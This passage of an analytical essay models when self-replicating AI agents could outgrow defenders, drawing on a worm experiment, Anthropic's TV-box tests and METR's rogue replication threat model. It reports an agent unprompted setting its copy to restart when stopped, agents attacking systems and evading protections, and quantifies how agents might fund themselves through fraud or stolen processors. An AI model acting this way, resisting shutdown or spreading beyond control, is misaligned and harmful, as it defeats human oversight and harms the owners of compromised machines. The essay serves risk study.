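If each agent compromises five hosts and 10% of those hosts can run the model, R is 0.5, so the population of agents halves in each generation. Starting from 100 agents, the worm would compromise 500 hosts in the first generation, 250 in the second, and about 1,000 in total before it died out. A company that saw its machines being compromised might reasonably conclude that the worm was spreading out of control.

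The boundary is A = 1/g. An agent has to compromise more than ten hosts when one compromised host in ten can run the model, and more than 100 when one in 100 can. Unlike g, the usable share v covers every host the agent tries, including those it fails to enter.

A compromise rate therefore cannot substitute for a replication rate. A new model that broke into twice as many cameras but no more machines with graphics processors would double A, halve g and leave R unchanged. A smaller model that ran on ordinary office computers could raise g several-fold without being any better at hacking. A test that counted only compromised hosts would show a large increase in danger in the first case and none in the second.

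Hosts that cannot run the model still matter if they give access to hosts that can. The Toronto network was flat (every machine could reach every other), so the worm never had to go through a printer to reach another host. Many real networks have internal barriers, and a compromised printer might let an agent reach a processor that it otherwise could not.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a worm like this would need to survive to replace itself. About one in six of the hosts it took over was among the five designated for graphics processors. One new agent therefore required about six compromises, or about nine given that installation succeeded 69% of the time. Each run had the equivalent of two processors from the pool, which supported 23 compromises in a week, or 11 to 12 per processor. At that pace, an agent with one processor would have to survive five to six days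 to make the nine compromises needed to replace itself.

That figure may be too high for the test network, because the processors were probably not busy throughout and the worm was running out of targets by the end. It is far too low for a network where most machines are well protected. The researchers also chose the share of one in six when they designed the test network. They estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors in four years, most of them able to run the model. But many of those sit together in a few large facilities, so we can't tell from the total what share of a typical company's machines could run it.

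### What a test without defenders can measure

Nobody acted on the network's activity logs, and the researchers installed no software to detect or block the worm. The loss fraction μ and the critical success rate were therefore effectively zero.

If the worm had succeeded in 1% of attempts instead of 32%, more than half of the runs would have produced no copies, assuming the average of 64 attempts per run. An observer might have judged such a worm harmless, but it too would have spread given more time, because no agent was ever lost. The length of the experiment, rather than a replication threshold, would have separated the strong worm from the weak one.

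Tests without defenses still supply other parts of the calculation, including how often attempts succeed, where they fail, and how fast the worm spreads. Here, most failures came from faulty attack code, so a model that was better at programming might raise the success rate considerably. A longest chain of 5.1 generations in seven days means roughly 33 hours per hop, and the worm took about five days to reach half of the network. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls that each target required. Chains of up to seven generations are also good evidence that copies of copies still work.

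The growth curve is harder to use because the number of infected hosts initially rose in a nearly straight line, whereas the growth equation predicts a curve that steepens as new copies also replicate. The copies in each run shared the same processors and the same 33 targets, and either limit might explain the difference.

The researchers' closest test of removal was accidental. In an extra run, which they excluded from the main results, they had mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the agents but overlooked one, which still had the passwords and spread across the network again. Removing almost all the agents once had reduced the population but did not change R. To end growth, defenders would have had to keep removing agents or lower the worm's success rate by changing the passwords.

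On two other occasions, an agent set its copy to restart automatically if stopped, although its instructions did not ask for this. Stopping such a copy would only interrupt it, so an evaluator who counted every stopped process as a loss would overestimate μ.

### Adding defenders

A defended version of the experiment would record when each agent started, when defenders removed it and whether it returned. It would need separate figures for hosts that run the model, because losing one of them harms the population far more than losing a camera. From these records, an evaluator could calculate A, g and the survival time directly and check whether agents replaced themselves.

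*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers and defenders on the same networks, though not to study replication. Attackers had success rates of 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. In one scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker from compromising any of 15 hosts. In another, it tripled the time to compromise and reduced the number of compromised hosts by 45%. A defender that cut A by 45% would lower a worm's R from 1.5 to about 0.83.

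One defended test would still give μ for only one set of defenders. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) shows how an experiment might vary the conditions. Across 134 episodes, the researchers randomly varied the attacker's strategy, the network's layout and whether simulated employees were using it. They also penalised defenders for their own actions. The defender that kept the attacker's damage lowest had the highest average penalty for its actions. Real organisations face the same trade-off when they decide whether to disconnect a machine that might be infected, so the loss rate depends partly on how much disruption they will tolerate.

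### Is an extra infection free?

Guan and colleagues write that each new infection adds nothing to the attacker's costs because the worm runs on stolen computing power, though Nicolas Papernot, who led the research, says in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* that the cost would drop to "nearly zero" after launch. Forrester similarly describes the victims' infrastructure as part of the attacker's operating budget.

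This is plausible as a claim about the attacker's expenses, because a worm running on stolen processors, unlike an agent that buys its computing, does not have to keep finding money. But the main runs did not demonstrate it, since the researchers supplied the processors, and the separate installation trials began with hosts already under the agent's control. No single experiment followed the worm from its first break-in to a population running entirely on stolen computing.

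An infection that costs the attacker nothing still uses the population's processor time. Two processors running for a week provide 336 processor-hours, or about 16 for each of the 20.4 copies. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $33 per copy, paid by someone other than the attacker. The 16 hours used to infect a printer are also unavailable for infecting a machine that could run the model, which matters more for growth. Free computing removes the need for income, but R can still be below 1 if agents do not survive long enough to find suitable hosts.

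Attempts also carry a risk of discovery. Forrester expects the laboratory version to be easy to detect in a real company, because it moves slowly and does little to hide. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of leading defenders to remove the agent responsible. The agent then makes ten attempts on average and, at the measured 36% success rate, compromises an average of 3.6 hosts. If one in six of those hosts can run the model, R is at most 0.6, however little the computing costs.

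That calculation assumes defenders find the host running the model. If they notice an attack from a camera and disconnect only the camera, the agent loses a device it can attack from but can still run the model. Its survival time would then depend on whether defenders traced the camera's instructions back to the host.

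## Anthropic's home-device tests: when one agent needs many hosts

The weak devices used by the Toronto worm relied on a stronger machine to run the model. Weak devices can also run a model together if each holds part of it. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, tried this with cheap television boxes in their study of 12 October 2026. An agent that runs this way could spread through homes without a powerful processor, but it has to control many hosts at once, and losing one of them may stop it.

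### A model spread over fifteen boxes

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Each box ran its layers and passed the result on, so every word the model wrote depended on all 15 boxes.

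Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 1,400 an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that 4 gigabytes of memory is generous for such boxes, and that they gained speed from sharing a local network. Boxes in different homes would be slower. The test shows that this hardware can run a model, but because the researchers bought the boxes, it doesn't show that an agent could capture them.

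### Setting up unfamiliar hardware

A separate test measured whether a small model could get a model running on hardware it had not been prepared for. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. Tom's Hardware lists a small Nvidia computer, Apple Macs and a gaming PC among the nine, but also data-centre processors from Google and AMD, so the result is more about adaptability than household devices. It matters for the usable share of hosts because an agent that can adapt its software can run on more kinds of machine.

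The model also improved when it could read notes left by earlier instances. Its success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. In Palisade's experiment, later generations had done worse than the first.

Inherited notes could raise a population's R above the threshold. Suppose that a 45% success rate gives an R of 0.6, that R rises in proportion to the success rate, and that the improvement comes in equal steps. R would reach 1.12 in the fifth generation. A population of 100 agents would shrink to about 37 and then start to grow, even though nobody had released a better model.

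### A replication chain without the break-in

The replication test used eight simulated Android devices on a private network. The researchers left a debugging port open on the devices with no password, so an agent could enter without exploiting a flaw. They started one agent, which had to find the other devices, copy files to them and start a model on each.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on the devices. All the devices relied on the same server for the reasoning that spread the software, so under Crawley and Tanaka's counting rule the test probably began and ended with one agent.

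Zhou and Freeman report that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed the chain. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test finished unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but did not manage to do so usefully.

The three tests therefore involved four models, none of which did all the work. Gemma ran on the boxes, Qwen set up the unfamiliar hardware, GLM-5.2 directed the spread, and Llama was the model it installed. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the researchers as saying that, for now, "the floor and the ceiling do not cross". The floor is the capability that replication requires, and the ceiling is the capability of the best model the devices can hold.

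### What pooling does to the threshold

Pooling devices raises the ceiling, but it also makes growth harder. Suppose an agent needs m devices, captures new ones at rate λ, and keeps each for an average time L. Then λL is the number of devices an agent could capture in the average time it keeps one. If one device is enough to run an agent (m = 1), λL equals R and must be above 1 for growth, as before.

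Now let m be larger, and let an agent replace any device it loses. A population of N agents holds mN devices, captures λN per hour and loses mN/L per hour. It grows if

λL > m

Each agent has to capture m devices per device lifetime just to keep itself running. Only the surplus can go towards new agents.

The requirement is much higher if losing any device stops the agent for good. With m devices that fail independently at a constant rate, the first failure comes after an average of L/m. The agent captures λL/m devices in that time and needs m of them to start one successor, so growth requires

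λL > m²

| Devices per agent (m) | Captures needed per device lifetime if the agent can replace losses | Captures needed if any loss stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 15 | 15 | 225 |
| 250 | 250 | 62,500 |

The row for 15 corresponds to Anthropic's boxes. The last row is roughly what GLM-5.2 would need, since a terabyte would fill 250 boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. Pooling could in principle put today's capable models on cheap devices, but an agent of that size would have to replace a very large number of lost devices. Doubling a model's size roughly doubles m, so the larger model has to capture devices more than twice as fast to do better than the smaller one, or more than four times as fast if losing any device is fatal to the agent.

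Even the figure of 225 is lenient, because it counts a half-assembled group of devices as half an agent. If groups that are incomplete when their parent stops count for nothing, the requirement for 15 devices rises to about 317.

Other assumptions would lower the requirement. If all 15 boxes are in one building and go offline together, the agent lasts for L instead of L/15, and the requirement drops back to 15. Keeping each part of the model on two boxes would also lower it, because the agent would stop only if it lost both copies of the same part before replacing one. The agent would then need 30 boxes and, by a rough calculation, the requirement would be between 30 and 60, depending on how quickly the agent makes repairs. The requirement for the same model on the same hardware could therefore vary by a factor of ten or more, depending on how the model's software handles a missing box.

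This complicates Zhou and Freeman's claim that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. The claim holds for the population, but an individual agent without spare parts can fail at any of 15 points.

### From setup times to survival times

Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up another model and Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours. Conventional malware can start running within seconds if the target is what its author expected.

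The Gemma estimate's implications for survival depend on how much of the work an agent must repeat for each box. If the agent spends 71 to 150 hours on every box, always succeeds, and loses no time searching, a box must last an average of 44 to 94 days when the agent can replace losses, and 1.8 to 3.9 years when it can't. Even 44 days is well above the 14 days that Internet providers took to clean 92% of infections by Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, through quarantine, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

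An agent might instead work out the setup once and use a script for the other 14 boxes. If the scripted part takes almost no time, the required survival time falls to between three and six days with replacement, and to between 44 and 94 days without it. This version better fits the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman expect, because an agent that started from scratch on each of Gemma's 15 boxes would need at least six weeks to assemble a single successor.

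A hybrid worm could go further, using fixed code for routine captures and the model only for unfamiliar devices. Tom's Hardware considers this a real concern. Captures would be faster and fewer devices would have to run the model, but the more the worm relied on fixed code, the more it would resemble malware defenders already know.

Pooling devices may also shorten an agent's survival. Each device has to receive several gigabytes of weights, and devices that share a model must exchange data for every token. Tom's Hardware expects this traffic to make such a network very easy to detect. New hosts could download the weights from a public site instead of from another victim, which would hide the source of the transfer but not the constant traffic between devices.

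### How much the larger supply is worth

Household devices are attractive targets because they are numerous and often poorly secured. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly Android TV boxes, passed two million devices at its peak. At 15 boxes per agent, a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Anthropic puts the fleet's combined capacity at roughly 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre processor. By that estimate, one H100 has the capacity of 50,000 boxes, so an agent would gain more computing power by capturing even a few H100s than by hijacking devices in a large number of homes. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic also considered this possibility.

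Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up two million devices at 28 hours each would take around 6,300 agent-years. New agents would share that work, so the expansion would take much less calendar time. Growing from one agent to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or about 12 weeks if each doubling took five days and no devices were lost. Survival is a stronger objection than setup time, since the devices would have to stay infected for much of that period.

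The size of the supply affects the threshold indirectly, through the capture rate. If an agent spends nearly all of its time searching, and usable TV boxes are 100 times as common among the hosts it tries as usable graphics processors, it would capture boxes up to 100 times as fast. That more than makes up for needing 15 boxes if the agent can replace losses, but not if the requirement is 225. An agent that generates 0.39 tokens per second would also lose some of the gain, because it would take longer to deal with each box it found.

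### The projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman write that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match the capability of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". They measure this rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. They then estimate when a model in the 30-billion-parameter class will reach the index level of the models that completed the simplified chain.

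A general capability index may not accurately predict one particular skill. Two models with the same score may differ in how well they recover from mistakes over a long task, which is where the small models failed. An estimate based on the index of when small models will be capable enough could be too early or too late. GLM-5.2 was capable enough for the test, but a somewhat weaker model might have been too, in which case small models could reach the required level sooner.

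Failure today is also weak evidence that success is far away, because a modest gain in reliability at each step could make a model much more likely to finish a long task. In a hypothetical chain of 20 steps, a model that completes each step 90% of the time would finish 12% of attempts, and one that completes each step 97% of the time would finish 54%.

The larger omission is what the index does not measure, including finding vulnerable devices on the open Internet, getting past passwords, running at the speed of a TV box, and surviving removal. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would have shown only that it could enter devices with an open port and install software on simulated hardware. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the researchers as calling the result an upper bound on real-world success for this reason. The projection gives a date for one part of λ in the growth condition but does not estimate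 L, so a model could meet the projection on schedule and still have an R far below 1.

Small models have continued to improve since the study. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion parameters, about as many as the Gemma model on the boxes. It scored 48.2% on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, far ahead of the Gemma model, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される*. This fits the trend Anthropic extended, but a coding score does not show whether the model can complete a replication chain.

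Compression may matter as much as the score. A heavily compressed version of Inkling 2 Mini runs in 13 to 15 gigabytes of memory. If each TV box could spare 2 gigabytes, eight boxes would be enough, reducing the requirement from 15 captures to eight, or from 225 to 64. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so a lower capture rate might offset part of that gain.

### Exaggeration and likelihood

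Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". In his view, running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. The Townhall opinion piece *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) argues that the alarming conclusion comes from joining two experiments that had no real connection. It quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, who objects that the capable model ran on separate servers.

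Shwartz Ziv's point is the most damaging for a threshold calculation, because an agent's capture rate has to come from the same model that runs on the captured devices. Anthropic did not measure that rate, and it projected its estimate of growth in days from setup times. The charge of exaggeration is also fair for some of the claims around the study. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" within a year or sooner. A fleet with the computing power of 40 processors is weak support for that claim.

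Martin's summary is less fair to the study's technical claims, which include most of the necessary qualifications. It describes only the television boxes, which were never meant to show replication. Anthropic said that no fully autonomous rogue replicator exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. The researchers also called their expectation of a world full of agents, some outside human control, "a prediction that goes beyond our experiments".

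Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a position between the two. She told reporters that it was reasonable to consider the scenario after three months of revelations about rogue AI activity, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is. Geo News quotes her as saying "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". A growth model could show whether an agent would spread once it was loose on real devices, if someone measured λ and L there. It cannot give the probability of an outbreak, which also depends on whether anyone releases such an agent or fails to contain one.

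## METR's threat model: agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that can pay for computing doesn't have to capture any devices. METR analysed this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In its scenario, a model is outside its developer's control, and agents running it earn money, spend it on processors, start more agents and evade shutdown until their population is very large. METR found no decisive barrier to that outcome. One possible source of income is business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as an executive or a supplier and persuades an employee to transfer money. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

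*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), written by the team that became METR, had already named the main steps. It gives freelance work and cybercrime as examples of how an agent might make money.

### Premises tested since 2024

The first step no longer requires an agent to escape, because the weights of some models that can copy themselves are now readily available. Every model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment is open-weight. The 2023 paper allowed for this by not requiring an agent to steal its own weights, since they might be easy to obtain. Someone still has to start the agents replicating, or the agents have to start on their own. Air and colleagues cite AISI as reporting no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

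A second premise is that agents can work reliably for long periods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimates that autonomous replication requires the ability to complete tasks that take weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Air and colleagues report that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would reach a 40-hour working week around the end of 2026. The requirement of weeks seems more reasonable for running a business or a fraud than for copying, which took Palisade's agents about an hour on easy targets.

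The least tested premise is that agents can earn enough to pay for their own computing. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that fully independent self-funding agents do not yet exist. They cite a leading agent that completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard in a 2025 benchmark. They also mention a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $1.19 an hour before costs. That figure comes from one person's account of a single good week.

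Fraud may pay better, but tests have covered only parts of it. In a case study in *Small models, big threats* (2026), a language model handles all the correspondence in a business email fraud, but the study assumes the attacker already controls the company's email accounts. An independent agent would also have to get into those accounts, receive the money and keep it.

METR's estimate of the market looks somewhat high if it means losses reported in the United States. *Small models, big threats* puts losses from business email compromise at $2.9 billion in 2023, and IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, lists $3 billion for 2025. Five per cent of the 2025 figure is $150 million, and reaching $200 million would take nearly 7% of it, or 5% of a $4 billion market. Many victims never report a fraud, so the real market could easily be that large. But criminals may not keep everything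 their victims lose, since they may have to pay people to move the money and banks may reverse some transfers.

The broader point still holds, because agents could go beyond email fraud. IC3 lists $8.6 billion in losses from investment fraud, and 5% of that would be $430 million. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, victims lost nearly $893 million to AI-enabled fraud in 2025 across 22,364 complaints, or about $40,000 per complaint. But this category covers fraud by people who use AI as a tool, so the total doesn't show what an agent could earn alone.

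### The income threshold

Suppose an agent earns w dollars an hour, pays c dollars an hour to run, and needs K dollars to start a copy. If it survives for an average of L hours and spends all its profit on copies, it starts an average of

R = (w − c)L/K

copies in its lifetime. R is above 1 when

w > c + K/L

The agent has to cover its own running costs and also earn the price of one replacement before it is lost. With illustrative values of $2 an hour for running costs (c) and $50 for a replacement (K), it must earn more than $2.50 an hour if it survives for 100 hours and more than $7 an hour if it survives for ten.

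Qu and colleagues state two conditions separately. An agent funds itself if its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs, including failed attempts and transaction fees, and its lineage persists if new agents start faster than existing ones are taken down. In the notation used here, new agents start at a rate of (w − c)/K per existing agent, and existing ones disappear at a rate of 1/L. Requiring the first rate to exceed the second gives the income threshold, so the two conditions reduce to one. An agent that only breaks even has an R of zero, because it has nothing left to spend on copies.

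The threshold also helps interpret METR's conclusion about barriers, since a barrier can lower R without being decisive. An agent that earns $8.50 an hour and survives for 25 hours, with c and K as before, has an R of 3.25. If websites ban it so often that its income halves, R falls to about 1.1. If identity checks double the cost of starting a copy, R falls to about 1.6. Neither measure alone stops growth, but together they reduce R to 0.56.

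The formula counts every dollar of profit toward the cost of a future copy, which is right only if the money can still be used after the agent is shut down. If each agent instead saves in its own account, loses the balance when it is shut down, and faces a constant risk of shutdown, the term K/L has to be divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The required income then rises from $7 to about $9.20 at ten hours' survival, but only from $2.50 to $2.72 at 100 hours.

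A shared account avoids this loss. Qu and colleagues describe a version in which all the agents use one cryptocurrency wallet set up by their developer, and point out that the developer could stop them by withdrawing the funds. In another version, each agent keeps a private wallet but pays part of its surplus to the developer. If it pays half, the surplus needed for growth doubles, and the threshold becomes $3 at 100 hours and $12 at ten hours.

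Averages are also a poor guide to what one agent would earn, because fraud brings in rare, large payments. At the $2.50 threshold, an agent that lives for 100 hours has to earn $250. If one agent in 160 obtained $40,000 and the rest earned nothing, the average would be $250. But the other 159 agents would have needed someone else's money to pay for their computing in the meantime, and a population that started with a single agent would almost certainly die out before its first success.

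### Rented and stolen processors

The price of $2 an hour is out of date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions for Nvidia's H100 processor stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for a 35% rise in H100 rents since January 2026. Rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

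An agent on stolen hardware pays no rent. The table compares the two cases, keeping K at $50 for both.

| Average survival time | Income needed, rented at $2 | Income needed, rented at $2.74 | Income needed, stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $7.00 | $7.74 | $5.00 |
| 100 hours | $2.50 | $3.24 | $0.50 |
| 240 hours | $2.21 | $2.95 | $0.21 |

If agents survived equally long on stolen and rented processors, stealing would always be cheaper. But the owner of a stolen processor has more reason to look for the agent than a cloud company with a paying customer. An agent that lasts ten hours on stolen hardware needs $5 an hour, compared with $3.24 for one that rents and lasts 100 hours. With these numbers, stealing is better only if the agent lasts longer than about 15 hours on a stolen processor.

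There seems to be no published comparison of how long agents, or any intruders, last on stolen and rented machines. Crawley and Tanaka mention cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, as a precedent for running agents this way. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. At that rate, an agent would keep a stolen processor for far more than 15 hours, though it might lose a busy and expensive one much sooner. Renting can also attract attention, since the company sees who pays and how heavily each customer uses the machines.

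If breaking in costs no money either, K is also zero and income no longer matters. The success rate then limits growth, as it did for Palisade's agents.

For renters, the terms of payment could matter more than the hourly price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that hourly rentals were sold out for every type of processor in early 2026, and that one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. If an agent could find only a supplier who wanted a month's rent in advance, it would have to pay about $2,000 at $2.74 an hour, and it would lose that money if it were shut down early. With an average survival time of 100 hours, it would have to earn about $20 an hour instead of $3.24.

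Cheaper models lower the threshold mainly for agents that survive for a long time. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the two H100s needed to run Qwen3.5-122B costs $5 to $8 an hour, while renting the single older A100 needed for Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2. Qu and colleagues mention a model with a reported running cost of about $1 an hour. Cutting the running cost c from $2.74 to $1 an hour reduces the required income by more than half if agents survive for 100 hours, but by less than a quarter if they survive for ten, because most of the money then goes on replacing lost agents.

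### What $200 million a year would buy

An income of $200 million a year would rent about 11,400 processors around the clock at $2 an hour each, about 8,300 at $2.74, or about 6,500 at the advertised price of $3.53. An income of $150 million, which is 5% of the email fraud losses reported for 2025, would rent about 6,200 at $2.74.

These totals don't account for the cost of replacing lost agents. With that cost included, $200 million a year supports about 7,000 agents if each uses one processor, costs $50 to replace and survives for 100 hours on average. If the average survival time is 10 hours, it supports about 2,900. The same budget would support fewer agents if each needed two H100s, and more if they could share a processor.

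A limited market therefore caps the population even if the first agents earn more than the threshold. Those agents might each earn far more than $3.24 an hour, but thousands competing for the same $200 million would each earn less, and growth would stop when average earnings fell to the threshold. The size of the fraud market mostly determines that cap. Whether growth starts depends on what a single agent can earn, and METR's assumption of a 5% market share isn't relevant to that.

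### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) describes how such a population might develop, in an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about rapid AI progress. Developers build the first model capable of replicating across cloud services in early 2026, and about six months later someone openly releases a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others send out agents with cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply. By November 2026, about 100,000 agents are running. Of these, 70% exist to earn money, 20% work on cyberwarfare with initial funding from states, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% are trying to cause destruction.

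Growing from one agent to 100,000 between mid-June and mid-November takes 16.6 doublings, or one roughly every nine days. But in the scenario many people release agents, and if they released 1,000 at the start, a doubling every 23 days would be enough.

For a population to grow at a particular speed, its agents have to earn more than the threshold. Doubling every nine days means growing by about 0.32% an hour, which at $50 per copy takes another 16 cents an hour from each agent. If rent is $2.74 an hour, each agent must then earn $3.40 an hour if it survives for 100 hours, or $7.90 if it survives for ten. To sustain the same growth, an agent that clears $1 an hour after rent has to survive for about 60 hours, and one that clears 50 cents for about six days. An agent that clears less than 16 cents can't sustain it however long it survives.

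In the scenario, most agents that earn money also pay some of it to the people who deployed them. If they pay half of their surplus, the required income rises to about $4.06 an hour for agents that survive 100 hours and about $13 an hour for those that survive ten.

A person could earn these hourly amounts in many countries, but the total is harder to believe. If each of the 70,000 agents devoted to making money used one H100 and earned $3.40 an hour, they would take in about $2.1 billion a year, or 70% of the email fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2025. In Ånestrand's scenario, the population reaches 1.7 million by mid-2027. Renting an H100 for each agent would cost about $41 billion a year, roughly double the total reported cybercrime losses of just over $20 billion that Alston Privacy gives for 2025. Lawful work, cheaper processors and running several agents on each processor would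 make the scenario easier to pay for, but so many new customers would push up rents in a market that was already short of processors.

### Looking for the population

No one seems to have reported a self-funding population of any size by the end of October 2026, let alone one near 100,000. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) still treated an AI escape as something that might happen soon. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguished agents that break into other systems or out of their own, both of which had happened, from agents that escape completely, which remained hypothetical.

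Each of the closest cases lacks part of the threat model. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a fleet of agents on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. The agents had tried to get around a mapping service's protections to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent traced them to evaluations of other companies' models, so someone else was paying for their computing. Qu and colleagues cite Spore.fun, a project in which agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets reproduce and compete. But they note that most such systems depend on income from issuing joke cryptocurrencies, which a change in one platform's rules could end.

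The scenario appears to have been wrong about timing and scale. Ånestrand described governments hurriedly assembling teams to hunt the agents by this point, and it is hard to see how a population that size could have gone unnoticed. Part of the technical premise held up better, since Palisade had open-weight models copying themselves between deliberately weakened servers by May 2026. We can't tell from the missing population which other premise failed. Agents may earn too little or disappear too quickly, or perhaps nobody has seriously tried to release them.

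It also doesn't rule out a small population. The researchers who found the Tencent fleet believe there are probably "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet", though they were not referring to agents that fund themselves. If one self-funding agent had started at the beginning of September and its population had doubled every nine days, about 100 agents would have been running by the end of October, with a total rent of less than $7,000 a day.

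## How far assumptions about defenders decide the answer

The main objection to deriving replication thresholds from growth models is that the answer may depend more on defenders than on the agent. If self-funding agents have failed to multiply because they disappear too quickly, their survival time matters as much as their capabilities, and nobody has measured how long they survive.

With s as the success rate on usable hosts and v as the usable share, the reproduction number is

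R = κsvL/τ

Every factor counts equally, so the least certain ones contribute most of the uncertainty in R. Evaluators can measure s, κ and τ on test machines, at least roughly. But v and L depend on other people's computers and on how quickly those people respond to an intruder. If a developer sets R to 1 and solves for s, the result is only as reliable as the guesses for v and L.

### How much of the uncertainty lies outside the laboratory

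The table illustrates how lopsided this can be. It gives each factor a standard deviation in log10 units, where 1 means the true value is probably within a factor of ten of the estimate. The values are invented, although 0.15 is close to the uncertainty in Palisade's success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval: 8% to 31%).

| Factor | Standard deviation (log10) | As a multiple | Variance | Share of total variance |
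|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on usable hosts (s) | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.0225 | 1.1% |
| Copies per success (κ) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 1.9% |
| Attempt time (τ) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 1.9% |
| Usable share (v) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 47.6% |
| Survival time (L) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 47.6% |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances add if the factors vary independently. The total variance is about 2.1, and v and L account for 95% of it. The standard deviation of log R is 1.45, so R could easily be 28 times higher or lower than the estimate. If evaluators measured s, κ and τ perfectly, this uncertainty would only fall from 28-fold to 26-fold. If they instead learned L as precisely as they know τ, it would fall to about 12-fold.

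The 95% depends on the invented inputs, but the pattern is fairly robust, since v and L would still account for 83% of the variance if each had a standard deviation of 0.5. The two may also be correlated. If people neglect their computers more than expected, more machines are open to attack and agents last longer on them. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the factor from 28 to 58.

Suppose the best estimate of R is 0.1 and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that R is actually above 1 is then about 25%. A new model with twice the success rate raises that chance to only 31%, but a large enough gain in ability still matters. The success rate on Palisade's test machines rose more than fourteenfold between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, which would raise the chance from 25% to 54%. A gain that large can't happen again on those machines, because Opus 4.6 already succeeds in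 81% of trials.

### How long intruders stay

The best data on survival concern human intruders. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers. One kind of malware that runs on network equipment went undetected for nearly 400 days.

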